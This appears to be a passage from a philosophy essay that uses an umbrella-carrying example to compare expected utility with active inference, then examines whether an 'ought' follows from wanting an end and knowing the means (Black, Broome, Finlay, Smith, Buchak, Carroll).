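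Risk is a measure of how far the outcomes that Ann predicts for an act differ from her target. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$G(A) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid A)\,\log\frac{P(o \mid A)}{g(o)}$$

Da Costa and colleagues split this into two parts:

$$G(A) = \underbrace{\sum_{o} P(o \mid A)\,\bigl(-\log g(o)\bigr)}_{\text{expected surprise}} \;-\; \underbrace{\Bigl(-\sum_{o} P(o \mid A)\,\log P(o \mid A)\Bigr)}_{\text{entropy}}$$

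"Surprise" is a technical term for how improbable an outcome is according to $g$, not a feeling. Minimizing expected surprise is the same as maximizing expected utility. Entropy measures how uncertain the outcome is. It is 0 when an act has only one possible outcome and grows as the probability spreads over several. Because the formula subtracts entropy, an uncertain outcome counts in an act's favor.

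When rain has a 25% chance, this changes the advice:

| | Expected surprise | Entropy | Divergence from $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann carries the umbrella | 2.127 | 0 | 2.127 |
| Ann leaves it at home | 2.627 | 0.562 | 2.065 |

A lower score is better, so Ann leaves the umbrella at home, which scores 2.06 against 2.13 for carrying it. Expected utility favours carrying it, at −2 against −2.5 for leaving it. The two rules disagree whenever the chance of rain is between 20% and about 25.7%. At 30% both favour carrying it.

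*Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) traces an agent's tendency to seek out information to the bonus for uncertainty. An agent that only maximizes expected $\log g$ has no such tendency built in. The bonus makes sense for someone in an unfamiliar city if trying a new street today will help them do better tomorrow.

It makes less sense for Ann. If she leaves the umbrella at home, she will learn from her clothes whether it rained, but she could also learn that while carrying an umbrella.

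The bonus depends on how we divide up the outcomes. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) distinguishes risk over the hidden states of the world from risk over outcomes. Suppose we include the weather in the outcomes, so that "dry under the umbrella in the rain" and "dry with the umbrella in sunshine" count separately, each with a utility of −2. The result of carrying the umbrella is then as uncertain as the weather, so both acts get the same bonus of 0.562. The bonuses cancel, and at a 25% chance of rain Ann should carry the umbrella after all. Expected utility gives the same answer whether we count one outcome or two.

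The bonus also depends on the unit of utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves the unit open, and multiplying all of Ann's utilities by ten makes no difference to what she should do if she maximizes expected utility. If she minimizes divergence, it lowers the chance of rain at which she should start carrying the umbrella from 25.7% to 20.5%. Dividing them by ten raises it to about 76%. Da Costa and colleagues include a number, $\beta$, by which they multiply the rewards, and which represents how motivated the agent is. For a single decision like Ann's, they prove that active inference maximizes reward in the limit as $\beta$ grows without bound. (For plans with several steps, the standard method can fail even in that limit, and a more elaborate version is needed.)

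An agent that really aimed to match $g$ would sometimes prefer a gamble between its best outcome and a worse one to the best outcome for certain, which violates the independence axiom. Suppose rain is impossible. Leaving the umbrella at home gives Ann exactly what she likes best, but its divergence from $g$ is 0.127, because $g$ also gives a probability of 0.119 to being dry with an umbrella. She would match $g$ almost perfectly by carrying the umbrella at random on about 12% of cloudless days. The standard method doesn't consider this option because it compares only fixed courses of action.

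People may still decide in roughly this way. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2014), in *The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes*, analysed the choices of 24 of the 26 people who played a waiting game. In each round a player could accept between 9 and 35 pence, or wait for a possible 80 pence at the risk of losing everything. Accepting ends the uncertainty, so the entropy term favours waiting. The players' choices strongly supported a model that included this term over models that used expected utility alone. But this doesn't show that people ought to choose this way, because a player who waits too long for 80 pence may be making a mistake.

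### Whether the target is a forecast

For active inference to get advice from predictions, $g$ should be a prediction, but $g$ conflicts with the prediction Ann already has. Her world model gives a 30% chance of a soaking if she leaves the umbrella at home, while $g$ puts the chance at about one in 25,000, whatever she does.

We can tell which of these she believes by offering her a bet. Suppose Ann has decided to leave the umbrella at home, and someone offers her a dollar now if she agrees to pay a thousand dollars if she gets soaked. If she believed $g$, she would take the bet, since her expected loss would be about four cents. With a 30% chance of rain, her expected loss would be $300. Ann will turn down the bet, because she uses the forecast to judge what will happen and $g$ only to judge how much she would like it.

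Other people can accept the same forecast and have different targets. Ben's $g$ gives a soaking a probability of about 0.006, because he minds it less, and the target of the walker with reversed preferences, from the proof about reversing signs, gives it 0.9996. All three can still bet on the rain at the same odds.

*Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) explains that, in its framework, having no preferences about something amounts to liking whatever one predicts will happen. The risk is then zero. If Ann's target for each act were what she predicted would follow from it, carrying the umbrella and leaving it would both have zero risk, and she would have no reason to choose one over the other.

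A related objection, the dark room problem, is that an agent that only wanted its predictions to come true could shut itself in a dark, quiet room, where nothing unexpected happens. Friston and his co-authors write that friends and colleagues "invariably" raise this when they first hear of the theory. They reply that the objection is in one sense right, and a nice description of going to bed, but that nobody can stay in bed forever, because they would eventually encounter surprising states such as dehydration.

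This reply works only if dehydration is surprising. A person locked in a room without water can predict quite accurately that she will become dehydrated. Dehydration is surprising only relative to a distribution that gives high probability to being well hydrated regardless of the evidence, and such a distribution is a target like $g$. Levine accordingly lists the goal distribution as one of the standard answers to the dark room problem, along with the value the theory places on information.

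In most of these systems, the target comes from a designer, not from the forecast. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) notes that someone has to specify the preference distribution in advance, because active inference agents generally can't learn what they should do.

### Economy or a complete account

Some supporters accept that the agent's expectations conflict with the evidence and make that conflict part of the theory. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum distinguish this version from a later one in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*. Their subject is predictive processing, a family of theories on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce the error. Its admirers like that it seems to explain the whole mind with a single kind of state. Humeans, by contrast, believe that people need both beliefs and desires to act.

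On the earlier version, which Junker and colleagues call optimistic predictive processing, an agent has only predictions, some of which it won't give up. A hungry animal in a dark room keeps predicting a full stomach, so the only way it can remove the error is to go out and eat. Ann would predict that she is dry and reach for the umbrella to avoid being wrong.

The problem with this view is that people sometimes need to change what they want. Junker and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Colin Klein, in which someone predicts that she will drink water when she is thirsty, and then learns that the water is contaminated. To explain why she normally drinks, the prediction has to stay fixed despite evidence against it, but it has to change in response to evidence to explain why she now stops. She could have a more complicated prediction, such as "unless the water is contaminated,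 I drink when I am thirsty", but she would need an exception for practically everything that could go wrong. If she has desires as well as beliefs, she can keep her beliefs about thirst and water and stop wanting to drink the water.

The philosopher Andy Clark defends the economical version, in which desires are predictions of what a person would observe if she acted. He thinks they differ in their time-scale and in how much weight the brain gives them. In Ann's case, her desire to be dry would be a heavily weighted prediction of being dry. Junker and colleagues reply that this leaves the weighting unexplained. If Ann herself adjusts the weights to suit what she wants, the explanation still relies on desire.

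The later version uses expected free energy, and Junker and colleagues call it preference predictive processing. They look at how researchers build these systems. One table, $A$, holds the probabilities of observations given the state of the world, and another, $B$, holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each plan. A third table, $C$, holds the preferred outcomes. Imagine an agent that prefers to see red but finds only blue wherever it goes. It updates $A$ and comes to expect blue, but $C$ stays the same, so it still prefers red. Since the agent can expect one thing and prefer another, it has something that works like a belief and something else that works like a desire.

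In their 2022 textbook on active inference, Thomas Parr and his co-authors say the theory replaces value with prior belief. Junker and colleagues answer that "belief" here is a technical term for any probability distribution over a set of states. Such a distribution can work as a belief or as a desire, depending on how the system uses it, and the prior in active inference serves as a standard for choosing plans.

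The theory could stay simple if the agent learned $C$ from experience, by the same rule it uses for everything else. Noor Sajid and her colleagues built agents that do this. The more often such an agent observes an outcome, the more it prefers that outcome. Suppose Ann learned her preferences this way, starting with a count of one for each of three outcomes. She goes out without an umbrella on twenty days and gets soaked on six of them. Her counts are now 15 for dry with free hands, 7 for soaked and 1 for dry with an umbrella, so she now prefers getting soaked to staying dry with an umbrella.

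Similarly, an agent in Sajid's simulations learned to seek out obstacles when it met them more often than its goal. People don't usually acquire tastes this way. As Junker and colleagues remark, someone can learn from one bite that she dislikes a dish.

They conclude that supporters face a dilemma. Supporters can keep a single kind of state and a single rule for updating it, but then they can't explain everything about how people act. Or they can explain more by letting the agent revise its preferences separately from its forecasts, but then the theory has both beliefs and desires, as its older rivals do.

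I find this persuasive as an account of the existing models, but it doesn't prove that no future learning rule could do better. Junker and colleagues allow that one might, though they expect it will need to represent value separately.

### Lewis's theorem applied to learning

Klein's challenge builds on David Lewis's 1988 theorem against treating desires as beliefs about what is good. In both, the problem arises when the agent learns something. News can change Ann's credence that staying dry is good without changing her credence that it is good *given that she stays dry*, but treating desires as beliefs about what is good requires the two to stay equal. Huw Price replied in 1989 that the strength of her desire should equal the conditional credence. That avoids the contradiction, but Ann still needs a view about what is good, which a forecast of rain doesn't contain.

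The theorem doesn't refute active inference, because $g$ isn't a credence that anything is good. On the boldest version of the theory, it is a credence about what will happen. But then there is a simpler problem with learning. Suppose Ann is halfway home without an umbrella when a storm breaks, and she becomes certain that she will get soaked. If $g$ were an ordinary credence, it would now give a soaking a probability of 1, and the surprise of a soaking would fall to zero. Ann would stop minding the rain as soon as she knew that she couldn't escape it. (This would be a great comfort to people in storms, but it isn't what happens.)

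Supporters avoid this by keeping $g$ fixed while Ann learns about the weather. Lewis wrote in a second paper, in 1996, that "Any values can go with any credences". A fixed $g$ fits that remark, since the same forecast can go with Ann's target, Ben's or anyone else's. But it fits because $g$ no longer responds to evidence as a belief does.

### Free energy and "ought"

A supporter can still say that $g$ belongs to the model. Researchers often use "generative model" for everything that the agent computes with, including its preferences, which is a legitimate use of the term. But then two agents can agree on every fact about the weather and still have different models. Saying that advice follows from the model would then mean that it follows from the forecast, the agent's preferences and a rule for combining them.

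Friston has a more ambitious argument for the rule. According to his free energy principle, anything that continues to exist will at least appear to predict its surroundings and minimize free energy. Junker and colleagues describe two readings. The principle may be a claim about the mechanisms inside living things, or it may mean only that we can describe living things as if they minimized free energy. On either reading, the principle is about what agents do.

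This makes it hard to explain how an agent could make a mistake. Ben copies Ann and carries an umbrella on most days when she does, although by his own utilities he ought to leave it at home when the chance of rain is 30%. If a state's value is a consequence of how often an agent occupies it, as Friston and colleagues hold, then carrying an umbrella in such weather has become valuable for Ben, and he is doing what he should. But an adviser who knows how little he minds the rain would want to tell him to leave the umbrella at home.

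The alternative is to treat minimizing expected free energy as a rule that agents ought to follow. Da Costa and colleagues call active inference a "normative framework". But this rule competes with expected utility. If the chance of rain is 25%, supporters of the two rules can agree on the forecast and on how much Ann minds each outcome, yet disagree about whether she should take her umbrella.

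## Whether wanting an end and knowing the means is enough for an "ought"

In 1964 the philosopher Max Black offered a short counterexample to the claim that nobody can get an "ought" from an "is". Bobby Fischer is playing chess against Mikhail Botvinnik and wants to checkmate him. The only way to do it is to move the queen. Therefore, Black argued, Fischer should move the queen. Both premises are descriptive, the conclusion tells Fischer what to do, and few people who hear the argument would ask for a third premise. If it works, perhaps Ann's wish to stay dry and her knowledge of umbrellas are enough too. (Black also seems to be the source of the name "Hume's Guillotine" for the is-ought gap, according to First Things.)

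### Whether Fischer should move the queen

The argument has two premises, that Fischer wants to checkmate Botvinnik and that moving the queen is the only way to do it, and it concludes that he should move the queen. A deductive argument is valid if its premises can't be true while its conclusion is false. Suppose that kidnappers will release a hostage only if Fischer loses. Both premises can still be true, however badly he wants to win, but he shouldn't move the queen. The argument is therefore invalid on the ordinary meaning of "should".

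Black's defenders could reply that this "should" is only about chess. The rules of chess require a player in check to move the king, block the attack or take the attacking piece, whatever kidnappers threaten. Similarly, Fischer should move the queen as far as winning the game is concerned. This reply saves the argument by making its conclusion much weaker, since Fischer can accept it and still wonder what to do about the hostage.

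J. L. Mackie interpreted conclusions of this kind as conditionals, so Black's would mean "If Fischer wants to mate Botvinnik, he should move the queen." But people can assert that conditional without knowing what Fischer wants. Black's argument includes the premise that Fischer does want to mate Botvinnik, and the only reason to include it is to reach a conclusion without the "if".

A chess example also may not be able to refute Hume at all. *On Hume's Is-Ought Thesis*, a set of brief notes on the debate, objects that Black took Hume to mean that only factual statements follow from factual statements, when Hume meant only that no *ethical* statement follows from them. "Fischer should move the queen" isn't an ethical statement, so it could refute the broader thesis without refuting the narrower one. But the logical principle that Pigden finds behind Hume's Law applies to chess as much as to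 ethics.

It is false that everyone should do whatever is the only way to get what they want, though adding this premise is the obvious way to make the argument valid.

### Detaching an "ought" from a want

Detaching is the inference from "if you want E, you ought to do M" and "you want E" to "you ought to do M". It looks like modus ponens, the inference from "if P, then Q" and "P" to "Q", which is one of the safest in logic. For example, if Max the fugitive ought to mingle with the crowd if he is trying to evade arrest, and he is trying to evade arrest, then detaching implies that he ought to mingle with the crowd. But *Oughts and ends* points out that he may have a moral duty to surrender, or may be able to establish his innocence quickly, so this conclusion may be false.

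If a man wants to murder someone without being detected, he ought to use poison. If his wanting this let us detach the "ought" and conclude that he ought to use poison, any end would justify the means to it, however wicked or foolish the end.

Some sentences of the same form cause no trouble. Two of Finlay's examples are "If you desire to smoke a cigarette, you ought to chew gum" and the advice that a person with an urge to drown her child ought to seek psychological help. We can safely detach both conclusions because the recommended act is a way to deal with the desire, not to satisfy it. The difficulty arises only when the act serves the desire, and we can't tell from the word "if" which kind of sentence we have.

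The problem also arises with harmless ends. Ann wants to be sure of staying dry, and with a 30% chance of rain, the only way is to carry her umbrella. She also wants her hands free, and the only way is to leave it at home. If we infer an "ought" from each want and its means, she ought to carry the umbrella and also ought to leave it at home. Maximizing expected utility avoids this conflict by weighing the two wants against each other first. But it doesn't solve the poisoner's case, since using poison may well maximize his expected utility.

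Philosophers traditionally thought that instrumental "oughts" were the easy ones. Finlay counts Kant, Wittgenstein and Mackie among them, and notes that many recent writers have instead tried to explain instrumental "oughts" in terms of categorical ones. He describes three solutions to the detaching problem and adds his own:

| Solution | What the conditional about the poisoner amounts to | What follows once he wants to kill |
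|---|---|---|
| The end must be one that the agent ought to have (Christine Korsgaard, Jean Hampton) | It is false, because he ought not to intend a murder | Nothing |
| The requirement covers the whole conditional (John Broome) | He ought to see to it that, if he intends the murder, he uses poison | He can comply by using poison or by giving up the murder |
| Wanting gives only a reason (Mark Schroeder) | If he wants to kill undetected, he has a reason to use poison | He has that reason, but others can outweigh it |
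| The "ought" stays relative to the end (Finlay) | In order to murder undetected, he ought to use poison | Only the same relative "ought" |

### Ends that an agent ought to have

Korsgaard and Hampton's solution gives the right answer about the poisoner, but it rules out too much. Finlay imagines discussing Max with Clifford. They agree that Max ought to face justice, and therefore ought not to mingle with the crowd. Finlay can still sensibly ask whether, in order to evade arrest, Max ought to mingle with the crowd, and Clifford can answer yes. If there were no instrumental "oughts" for bad ends, Clifford would have to say no, and detectives would find it harder to reason about what a fugitive ought to do to escape.

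Harmless ends are a problem too. Ann has no duty to dislike the rain, and Ben does nothing wrong by minding it less. If Ann ought to take the means only to ends that she ought to have, most advice about umbrellas is false. The same requirement makes Black's argument depend on whether Fischer ought to want checkmate, which is another "ought". We could require only that an end be *permissible*, but permission to want something doesn't explain why Ann ought to pursue it.

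### A requirement on the whole conditional

Broome's solution depends on the position of the "ought". Let $O$ stand for "the agent ought to see to it that", $E$ for intending the end and $M$ for taking the means. The two readings are

$$E \to O(M) \qquad \text{and} \qquad O(E \to M)$$

If $E$ is true, we can detach $O(M)$ from $E \to O(M)$, but not from $O(E \to M)$. The best thing for the poisoner is to have no intention to kill and to leave the poison alone, which satisfies $O(E \to M)$. His actual intention to kill doesn't change what would be best.

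For the same reason, Ann's intention to stay dry doesn't establish a plain "ought". Broome's requirement is that she carry the umbrella or give up the intention, and it doesn't favor either option. The constructivists' demand for consistent preferences is similar, since Ann could meet it by changing her mind about the bag of balls. Violating either requirement is a real mistake, but neither determines what she should do about the weather.

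Finlay credits Schroeder with a third way to comply, in which the agent makes the means stop working. Ann could punch holes in her umbrella so that carrying it would no longer keep her dry. She would then satisfy the requirement without carrying it or changing her plans. This is a peculiar way to be rational, but a defender of Broome could answer that other requirements, such as not wrecking one's own property, explain what is wrong with it.

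Broome's requirement is also about intending, whereas Black's first premise is only about wanting. People can sensibly want things they can't have together, as Ann does on cloudy mornings, but it would be irrational for her to *intend* both to carry the umbrella and to keep her hands free. To get from wanting to intending, she has to choose between her ends, which is the part of the decision she needed help with.

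### Wanting as a reason

Schroeder's solution allows detaching, but only a reason detaches. This works well with conflicting desires, because Ann can have a reason to carry the umbrella and a reason to leave it at home without contradiction. It also means the poisoner has a reason to use poison. Many people would say he has none, but it is hard to tell whether they mean that the reason doesn't exist or only that it could never justify the murder.

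To get from reasons to an "ought", Ann has to weigh them. One way is to restate the expected utility calculation in terms of reasons. The strength of her reason to carry the umbrella is the loss it saves her on average, $0.3 \times 10 = 3$, and the strength of her reason to leave it is the inconvenience of carrying it, 2. The first is stronger, so she ought to carry it. Wanting an end and knowing the means gave her the two reasons, but they didn't give her this rule for weighing them.

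### An "ought" that never detaches

Finlay objects that these three solutions weaken the original claim by adding conditions, allowing other options or replacing "ought" with something less demanding. On his own view, "ought" is about what is most likely given the end, so the original claim needs no change. Max ought to mingle with the crowd in order to evade arrest, but in order to be arrested, he ought *not* to. These claims are consistent, and learning what Max wants doesn't turn either into a plain "ought".

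Part of his explanation is that conditional probabilities don't detach either. Suppose there is a 30% chance of rain, and Ann is equally likely to take her umbrella or leave it. Given that she stays dry, the probability that she took it is about 0.59. But if she stays dry and we can see her umbrella in the hall, it would be silly to conclude that she probably took it, because the 0.59 doesn't take into account where the umbrella is.

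In a footnote, Finlay suggests why people say "if you want to evade arrest" when the wanting is irrelevant to whether the claim is true. He compares it with "If you want some biscuits, there's some on the table." The biscuits are there whether you want them or not, and the "if" clause only marks when the information is relevant. If Finlay is right, the inference doesn't need Black's first premise, that Fischer wants to mate Botvinnik. That premise only identifies the end under discussion. "In order to mate Botvinnik, he should move the queen" follows from the second premise and the meaning of "should".

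Finlay admits that "in order to" has another use. If Clifford asks why Max ought to mingle with the crowd, someone might answer, "Max ought to mingle with the crowd in order to evade arrest." Here the phrase gives the reason for a plain "ought", and the sentence is false if Max ought not to mingle with the crowd. This use is awkward for a theory on which every "ought" is relative to an end, and Finlay has to say that the speaker is relying on some further, unstated end.

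In later work, Finlay argues that solving the detaching problems requires an indefinitely large number of senses of "ought", and that comparing probabilities explains them better than the standard account in linguistics does. Finlay (2016), in *Ought of order*, goes further, calling it a mistake to include a ranking of possible worlds in the meaning of "ought", as the linguist Angelika Kratzer influentially did. "If you want" conditionals motivate his simpler theory.

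Finlay's solution seems the best of the four as an account of what people mean when they give advice about means. It is also the furthest from achieving what Black originally hoped for. Fischer wanted to know what to do, and knowing what he ought to do *in order to mate Botvinnik* helps only if he has already decided to try for mate.

### The tortoise and the umbrella

Suppose we avoid all these difficulties by adding the rule as an explicit premise:

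1. By Ann's own credences and utilities, carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of −2 and leaving it has −3.
2. Ann ought to do the act with the highest expected utility.
3. Therefore, Ann ought to carry the umbrella.

With premise 2, the argument is valid. But a dialogue Lewis Carroll published in 1895 casts doubt on how much a premise like this can do. Achilles shows a tortoise that two sides of a triangle are both equal to the same thing, and that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other. The tortoise accepts both statements, but not the conclusion that the two sides are equal. Achilles gets it to accept a further premise, that *if* the first two statements are true, the two sides are equal. The tortoise then asks why it should accept the conclusion now. Achilles adds another premise, and they are still adding premises long afterwards.

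Ann can behave like the tortoise. She accepts that carrying the umbrella has the highest expected utility and that she ought to do the act with the highest expected utility, but she stays in her chair. She could also accept a further premise, "If 1 and 2 are true, Ann ought to carry the umbrella". She could even accept the conclusion, along with the principle that people ought to do what they ought to do, and still not reach for the umbrella. At some point she has to act on the premises she has accepted instead of adding more.

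In *What kind of is-ought gap is there*, Magnus and Mandle explain that a scientist who generalizes from past observations can take on the risk of error in two ways. She can state a premise that connects what she has observed with what she hasn't, or she can follow a rule of inference that lets her draw the conclusion without a further premise. Ann could likewise treat "maximize expected utility" as a rule she follows instead of a sentence she believes. The regress then never begins, because a rule doesn't have to appear among the premises.

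Carroll's regress shows that Ann can't get from accepting premises to acting by accepting more premises, but it gives her no reason to prefer expected utility to a bad rule. A man who lets a horoscope decide whether he carries an umbrella is also following a rule, and he doesn't need an extra premise to act on it either.

### Whether the rule comes with being an agent

One way to justify the rule is to argue that following it is part of being an agent at all. Smith (2018), in *From Knowledge of Our Existence to Normative Knowledge*, makes such an argument using what the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson calls "goodness-fixing kinds". If you understand what it is to be a member of such a kind, you can rank its members from best to worst.

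The easiest example is the heart, whose function is to keep enough blood circulating. Hearts that do this are therefore better as hearts than ones that barely do it. We can then say that a heart is *supposed* to pump enough blood and is *defective* if it doesn't. Smith thinks we can understand all of this descriptively, so he concludes that there is no completely general gap between "is" and "ought".

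To apply this to people, Smith needs a kind they can know they belong to without relying on biology. He starts with Descartes in his armchair, wondering whether he knows anything. Someone who wonders this is thinking, and so exists. She also wanted to find something out and did so by directing her attention to the question. She must therefore be able to learn about the world and satisfy her desires in it, which makes her what Smith calls an agent.

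Agents also need to combine what they want with what they believe. Donald Davidson held that an action is a bodily movement caused "in the right way" by a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. Smith illustrates why "in the right way" is needed with an actor whose part requires her to shake nervously on stage. Her desire to play the part, and her belief that shaking is how to do it, make her so anxious that she freezes and shakes uncontrollably. Her movement matches what she wanted only by luck, because she would still have shaken if the part had required her to wring her hands.

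In a genuine action, a slightly different desire or belief would have changed the movement. Smith calls the ability behind this the capacity to be instrumentally rational and argues, following Carl Hempel, that it causes action alongside desire and belief, as a separate cause. This fits Carroll's problem well, since Ann isn't missing another belief while she sits in her chair, and the capacity to put her beliefs and desires together is something other than a belief.

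The capacity comes in degrees. Suppose John wants to get stronger and believes that both lifting weights and swimming would make him stronger. If he is only minimally rational, he connects his desire with one of them, and that is enough for him to act. If he is more rational, he also wants to swim, and is ready to do so if he finds the weights room closed. His desire for each activity is stronger the more he wants its result and the more confident he is that it will work. (When the two desires come out exactly equal, as when Ann faces a 20% chance of rain, he just has to pick. Smith's example is a shopper in front of identical packets of muesli.)

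Agents thus form a goodness-fixing kind. The best agents know a lot about the world, are good at getting what they want and are fully instrumentally rational. Smith defines what a person has reason to do as what her ideal counterpart, who has these capacities fully, would want her to do. An ideal Ann would presumably want the real Ann to take the umbrella when there is a 30% chance of rain.

There are other goodness-fixing kinds, possibly including "poisoner". A good poisoner chooses an untraceable substance, but a person can escape that standard by not being a poisoner. Smith answers that the standard for agents is privileged because it applies to everyone who can ask about it. Ann, for example, is already an agent when she asks whether she ought to be one.

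David Enoch objects to arguments of this type that a person might not care whether she counts as an agent. She could be content as a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but isn't subject to the standard in question. Defenders usually reply that only an agent asks for a reason to be one. This reply works for the minimal capacity for agency. But Smith himself stresses that a barely rational person still acts. She could accept that she ranks near the bottom and ask why she should be any better, since a weak heart also ranks low among hearts and nobody blames it for not trying harder.

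Smith admits that his "oughts" are modest. They don't settle whether anyone has a reason to do what is morally right, so the argument doesn't rule out that the poisoner's ideal counterpart might want him to use poison. Smith believes that every ideal agent would care about recognizably moral ends, but he defers the argument for this.

### Two rules at 15%

Suppose Smith is right that agents ought to combine the strength of their desires with their confidence in the means. He doesn't specify a formula. Say John's desire for strength measures 10 and his desire for knowledge 6, and he is 60% confident that lifting weights will make him strong but 90% confident that reading will give him knowledge. If he multiplies desire by confidence, lifting weights scores 6 and reading 5.4. If he squares his confidence before multiplying, lifting weights scores 3.6 and reading 4.86. Under both formulas, a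 stronger desire or greater confidence raises an activity's score, as Smith requires, but John would lift weights under the first and read under the second.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a rule that allows the second calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that her *risk-weighted expected utility* lets people decide how much weight to give to what happens in worse cases compared with better ones. For an act with a worse outcome $w$ and a better outcome $b$, where the better one has probability $p$, the formula is

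$$REU = u(w) + r(p)\,\bigl(u(b) - u(w)\bigr)$$

The agent starts with the utility of the worst possible outcome and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by $r(p)$ instead of by its probability $p$. The function $r$ goes from 0 to 1 and never decreases. If $r(p) = p$, this is the expected utility rule. If $r(p) = p^2$, an improvement that isn't certain gets a weight lower than its probability, so the agent is cautious.

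Suppose the chance of rain is 15%, so that leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of −1.5. Ann's worse outcome if she leaves it is a soaking, and her better one is a dry walk, which has a probability of 0.85. Squaring that probability gives

$$REU(\text{leave}) = -10 + 0.85^2 \times 10 = -2.775$$

Carrying the umbrella has a value of −2 under either rule because its result is certain. Ann should leave it at home if she maximizes expected utility and carry it if she follows the cautious rule. The cautious rule lowers her threshold for carrying it from a 20% chance of rain to about 10.6%. Ben's threshold falls from 40% to about 22.5%, so under the cautious rule he too should carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 30%.

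The umbrella's utility of −2 depends on the assumption that Ann maximizes expected utility. She arrived at it by judging that carrying the umbrella was as good as drawing from a bag with twenty black balls. If she had been following the cautious rule, the same judgment would give the umbrella a utility of $-10 + 0.8^2 \times 10 = -3.6$, and her threshold would again be 20%. So nobody can tell from this one choice which rule she follows. The two rules conflict here only if −2 measures how much she minds the umbrella independently of her choices between gambles.

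The rules can give different answers in more complicated choices. The economist Maurice Allais asked people to choose between a 10% chance of $5 million and an 11% chance of $1 million, and most prefer the first. He also asked them to choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people prefer the certain million.

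No utilities make both preferences agree with expected utility. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires

$$0.1\,u(\$5\text{m}) > 0.11\,u(\$1\text{m})$$

and the second requires

$$u(\$1\text{m}) > 0.89\,u(\$1\text{m}) + 0.1\,u(\$5\text{m}), \quad \text{that is,} \quad 0.11\,u(\$1\text{m}) > 0.1\,u(\$5\text{m})$$

The cautious rule allows them. If $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million has a utility of 2, the options in the first pair score 0.02 and 0.0121, and those in the second pair score 1 and 0.9901.

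Defenders of expected utility can say that most people are wrong here, or that winning nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than merely winning nothing, because of the regret. The second reply makes the preferences consistent by redescribing the outcomes, but redescribing outcomes this way could make any preferences consistent.

Buchak's side also argues that expected utility theory misdescribes why some people are cautious. One coffee drinker can't tolerate more than one cup, while another enjoys every cup equally but cares a great deal about being sure of getting some. Both prefer one cup to a coin toss between two cups and none. Expected utility theory can explain both preferences only if each drinker values a second cup less than the first, which isn't true of the drinker who enjoys every cup equally.

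The most widely discussed objection to rules like Buchak's is that they make people inconsistent over time. Suppose rain has a 15% chance and a coin toss will decide whether Ann goes out at all, where staying at home has a utility of 0. Before the toss, she considers what to do if she has to go:

| | Before the toss | After the toss sends her out |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | $-2 + 0.5^2 \times 2 = -1.5$ | −2 |
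| Leave it at home | $-10 + 0.925^2 \times 10 \approx -1.44$ | −2.775 |

She plans to leave the umbrella but then takes it, having learned nothing new about the weather. At breakfast she would even accept a small loss to have someone lock the umbrella away. If she maximized expected utility, she would leave it as planned. This is a serious objection to the alternatives to maximizing expected utility, since an agent who works against her own later choices seems bad at getting what she wants. Defenders of the alternatives reply either that their rule can avoid the inconsistency or that it is acceptable.

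Even if the objection succeeds, it needs a premise about how choices at different times *ought* to fit together. Someone who follows Buchak's rule has beliefs and desires and combines them systematically, so by Smith's minimal test she is as much an agent as anyone else. At 15%, Ann wanted an end and knew the means, but no "ought" followed until she chose between the rules.

### Conclusions that can be taken back

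Perhaps the inference does not need to be deductive. Quintelier and Zijlstra count "If you do not want to get wet, you ought to carry an umbrella" as a prescriptive statement, and they accept that no such statement follows deductively from descriptive ones. But they think it is often better to read an inference from "is" to "ought" as *defeasible*, meaning that the premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it, and new information can make the reasoner withdraw it.

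An ordinary example is "This looks red to me, so it is red." This is a good inference, because most things that look red are red. But if you then learn that the object is a daisy under a red light, you should give up the conclusion. By contrast, adding a premise can never make a valid deduction invalid.

Quintelier and Zijlstra apply the idea to research on human reasoning. Keith Stanovich and Richard West found that more intelligent people are more likely to reason logically in a certain task, and suggested that people ought to reason logically in it. Oaksford and Sellen pointed to a different task in which highly schizotypal people, who have some traits resembling those of schizophrenia, are more likely to reason logically, which suggests that people ought *not* to do so there. If both traits went with logical reasoning in the same task, someone would have to revise a conclusion. Quintelier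 and Zijlstra think it misses the point to accuse these researchers of breaking Hume's Law, because they claimed only that the findings *suggest* how people ought to reason.

This is an attractive way to treat detaching. From "Ann wants to stay dry" and "an umbrella will keep her dry", we infer that she ought to carry one, and we withdraw the conclusion if we learn that the chance of rain is 1%. Similarly, we can infer that Fischer should move the queen until we learn about the kidnappers. In the poisoner's case, we have the information that defeats the inference from the start. John Searle's argument that Jones ought to pay Smith five dollars because he promised to has the same sort of exceptions. It fails if Jones was an actor speaking his lines, or if Smith would spend the money on atrocities.

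Quintelier and Zijlstra concede to Hume that the deductive inference is invalid without a bridge principle. But if Qu is right that Hume also meant to exclude probable inferences from "is" to "ought", they still disagree with him and need to explain why the premises support the conclusion.

The explanation is easy for red things, because we can take the object into daylight and check. It is harder to see how anyone could check that people ought to take most of the means to what they want. Ronald Dworkin makes a similar point about the inference from "Jack is in great pain and you could easily help him" to "You have a moral duty to help him." He argues that it can't be a generalization from past cases, because that would assume you had such duties in the past, which is already a moral assumption.

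Magnus and Mandle answer that non-deductive inference includes more than generalizing from past cases. Scientists concluded that electrons exist without first observing some and generalizing from them. If inferences to unobservable things can be legitimate, inferences to "oughts" aren't illegitimate just because nobody has observed an "ought".

The comparison with science also supports the other side. Chemists who melt one sample of bismuth can infer the melting point of all bismuth, but nobody would do the same with wax. The philosopher John Norton explains that this is because bismuth is an element and wax is a variable mixture. A fact about bismuth licenses the inference, and if the chemists state that fact precisely enough, they can turn the inference into a valid deduction. If Ann's adviser tried to state what licenses her own inference, she would probably say that staying dry is a harmless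 end, that nobody needs the umbrella more than Ann does, and that people ought to take worthwhile means to harmless ends. The last of these is a bridge principle. Magnus and Mandle would let the adviser leave it unstated and treat it as a rule of inference, but she would still be relying on it.

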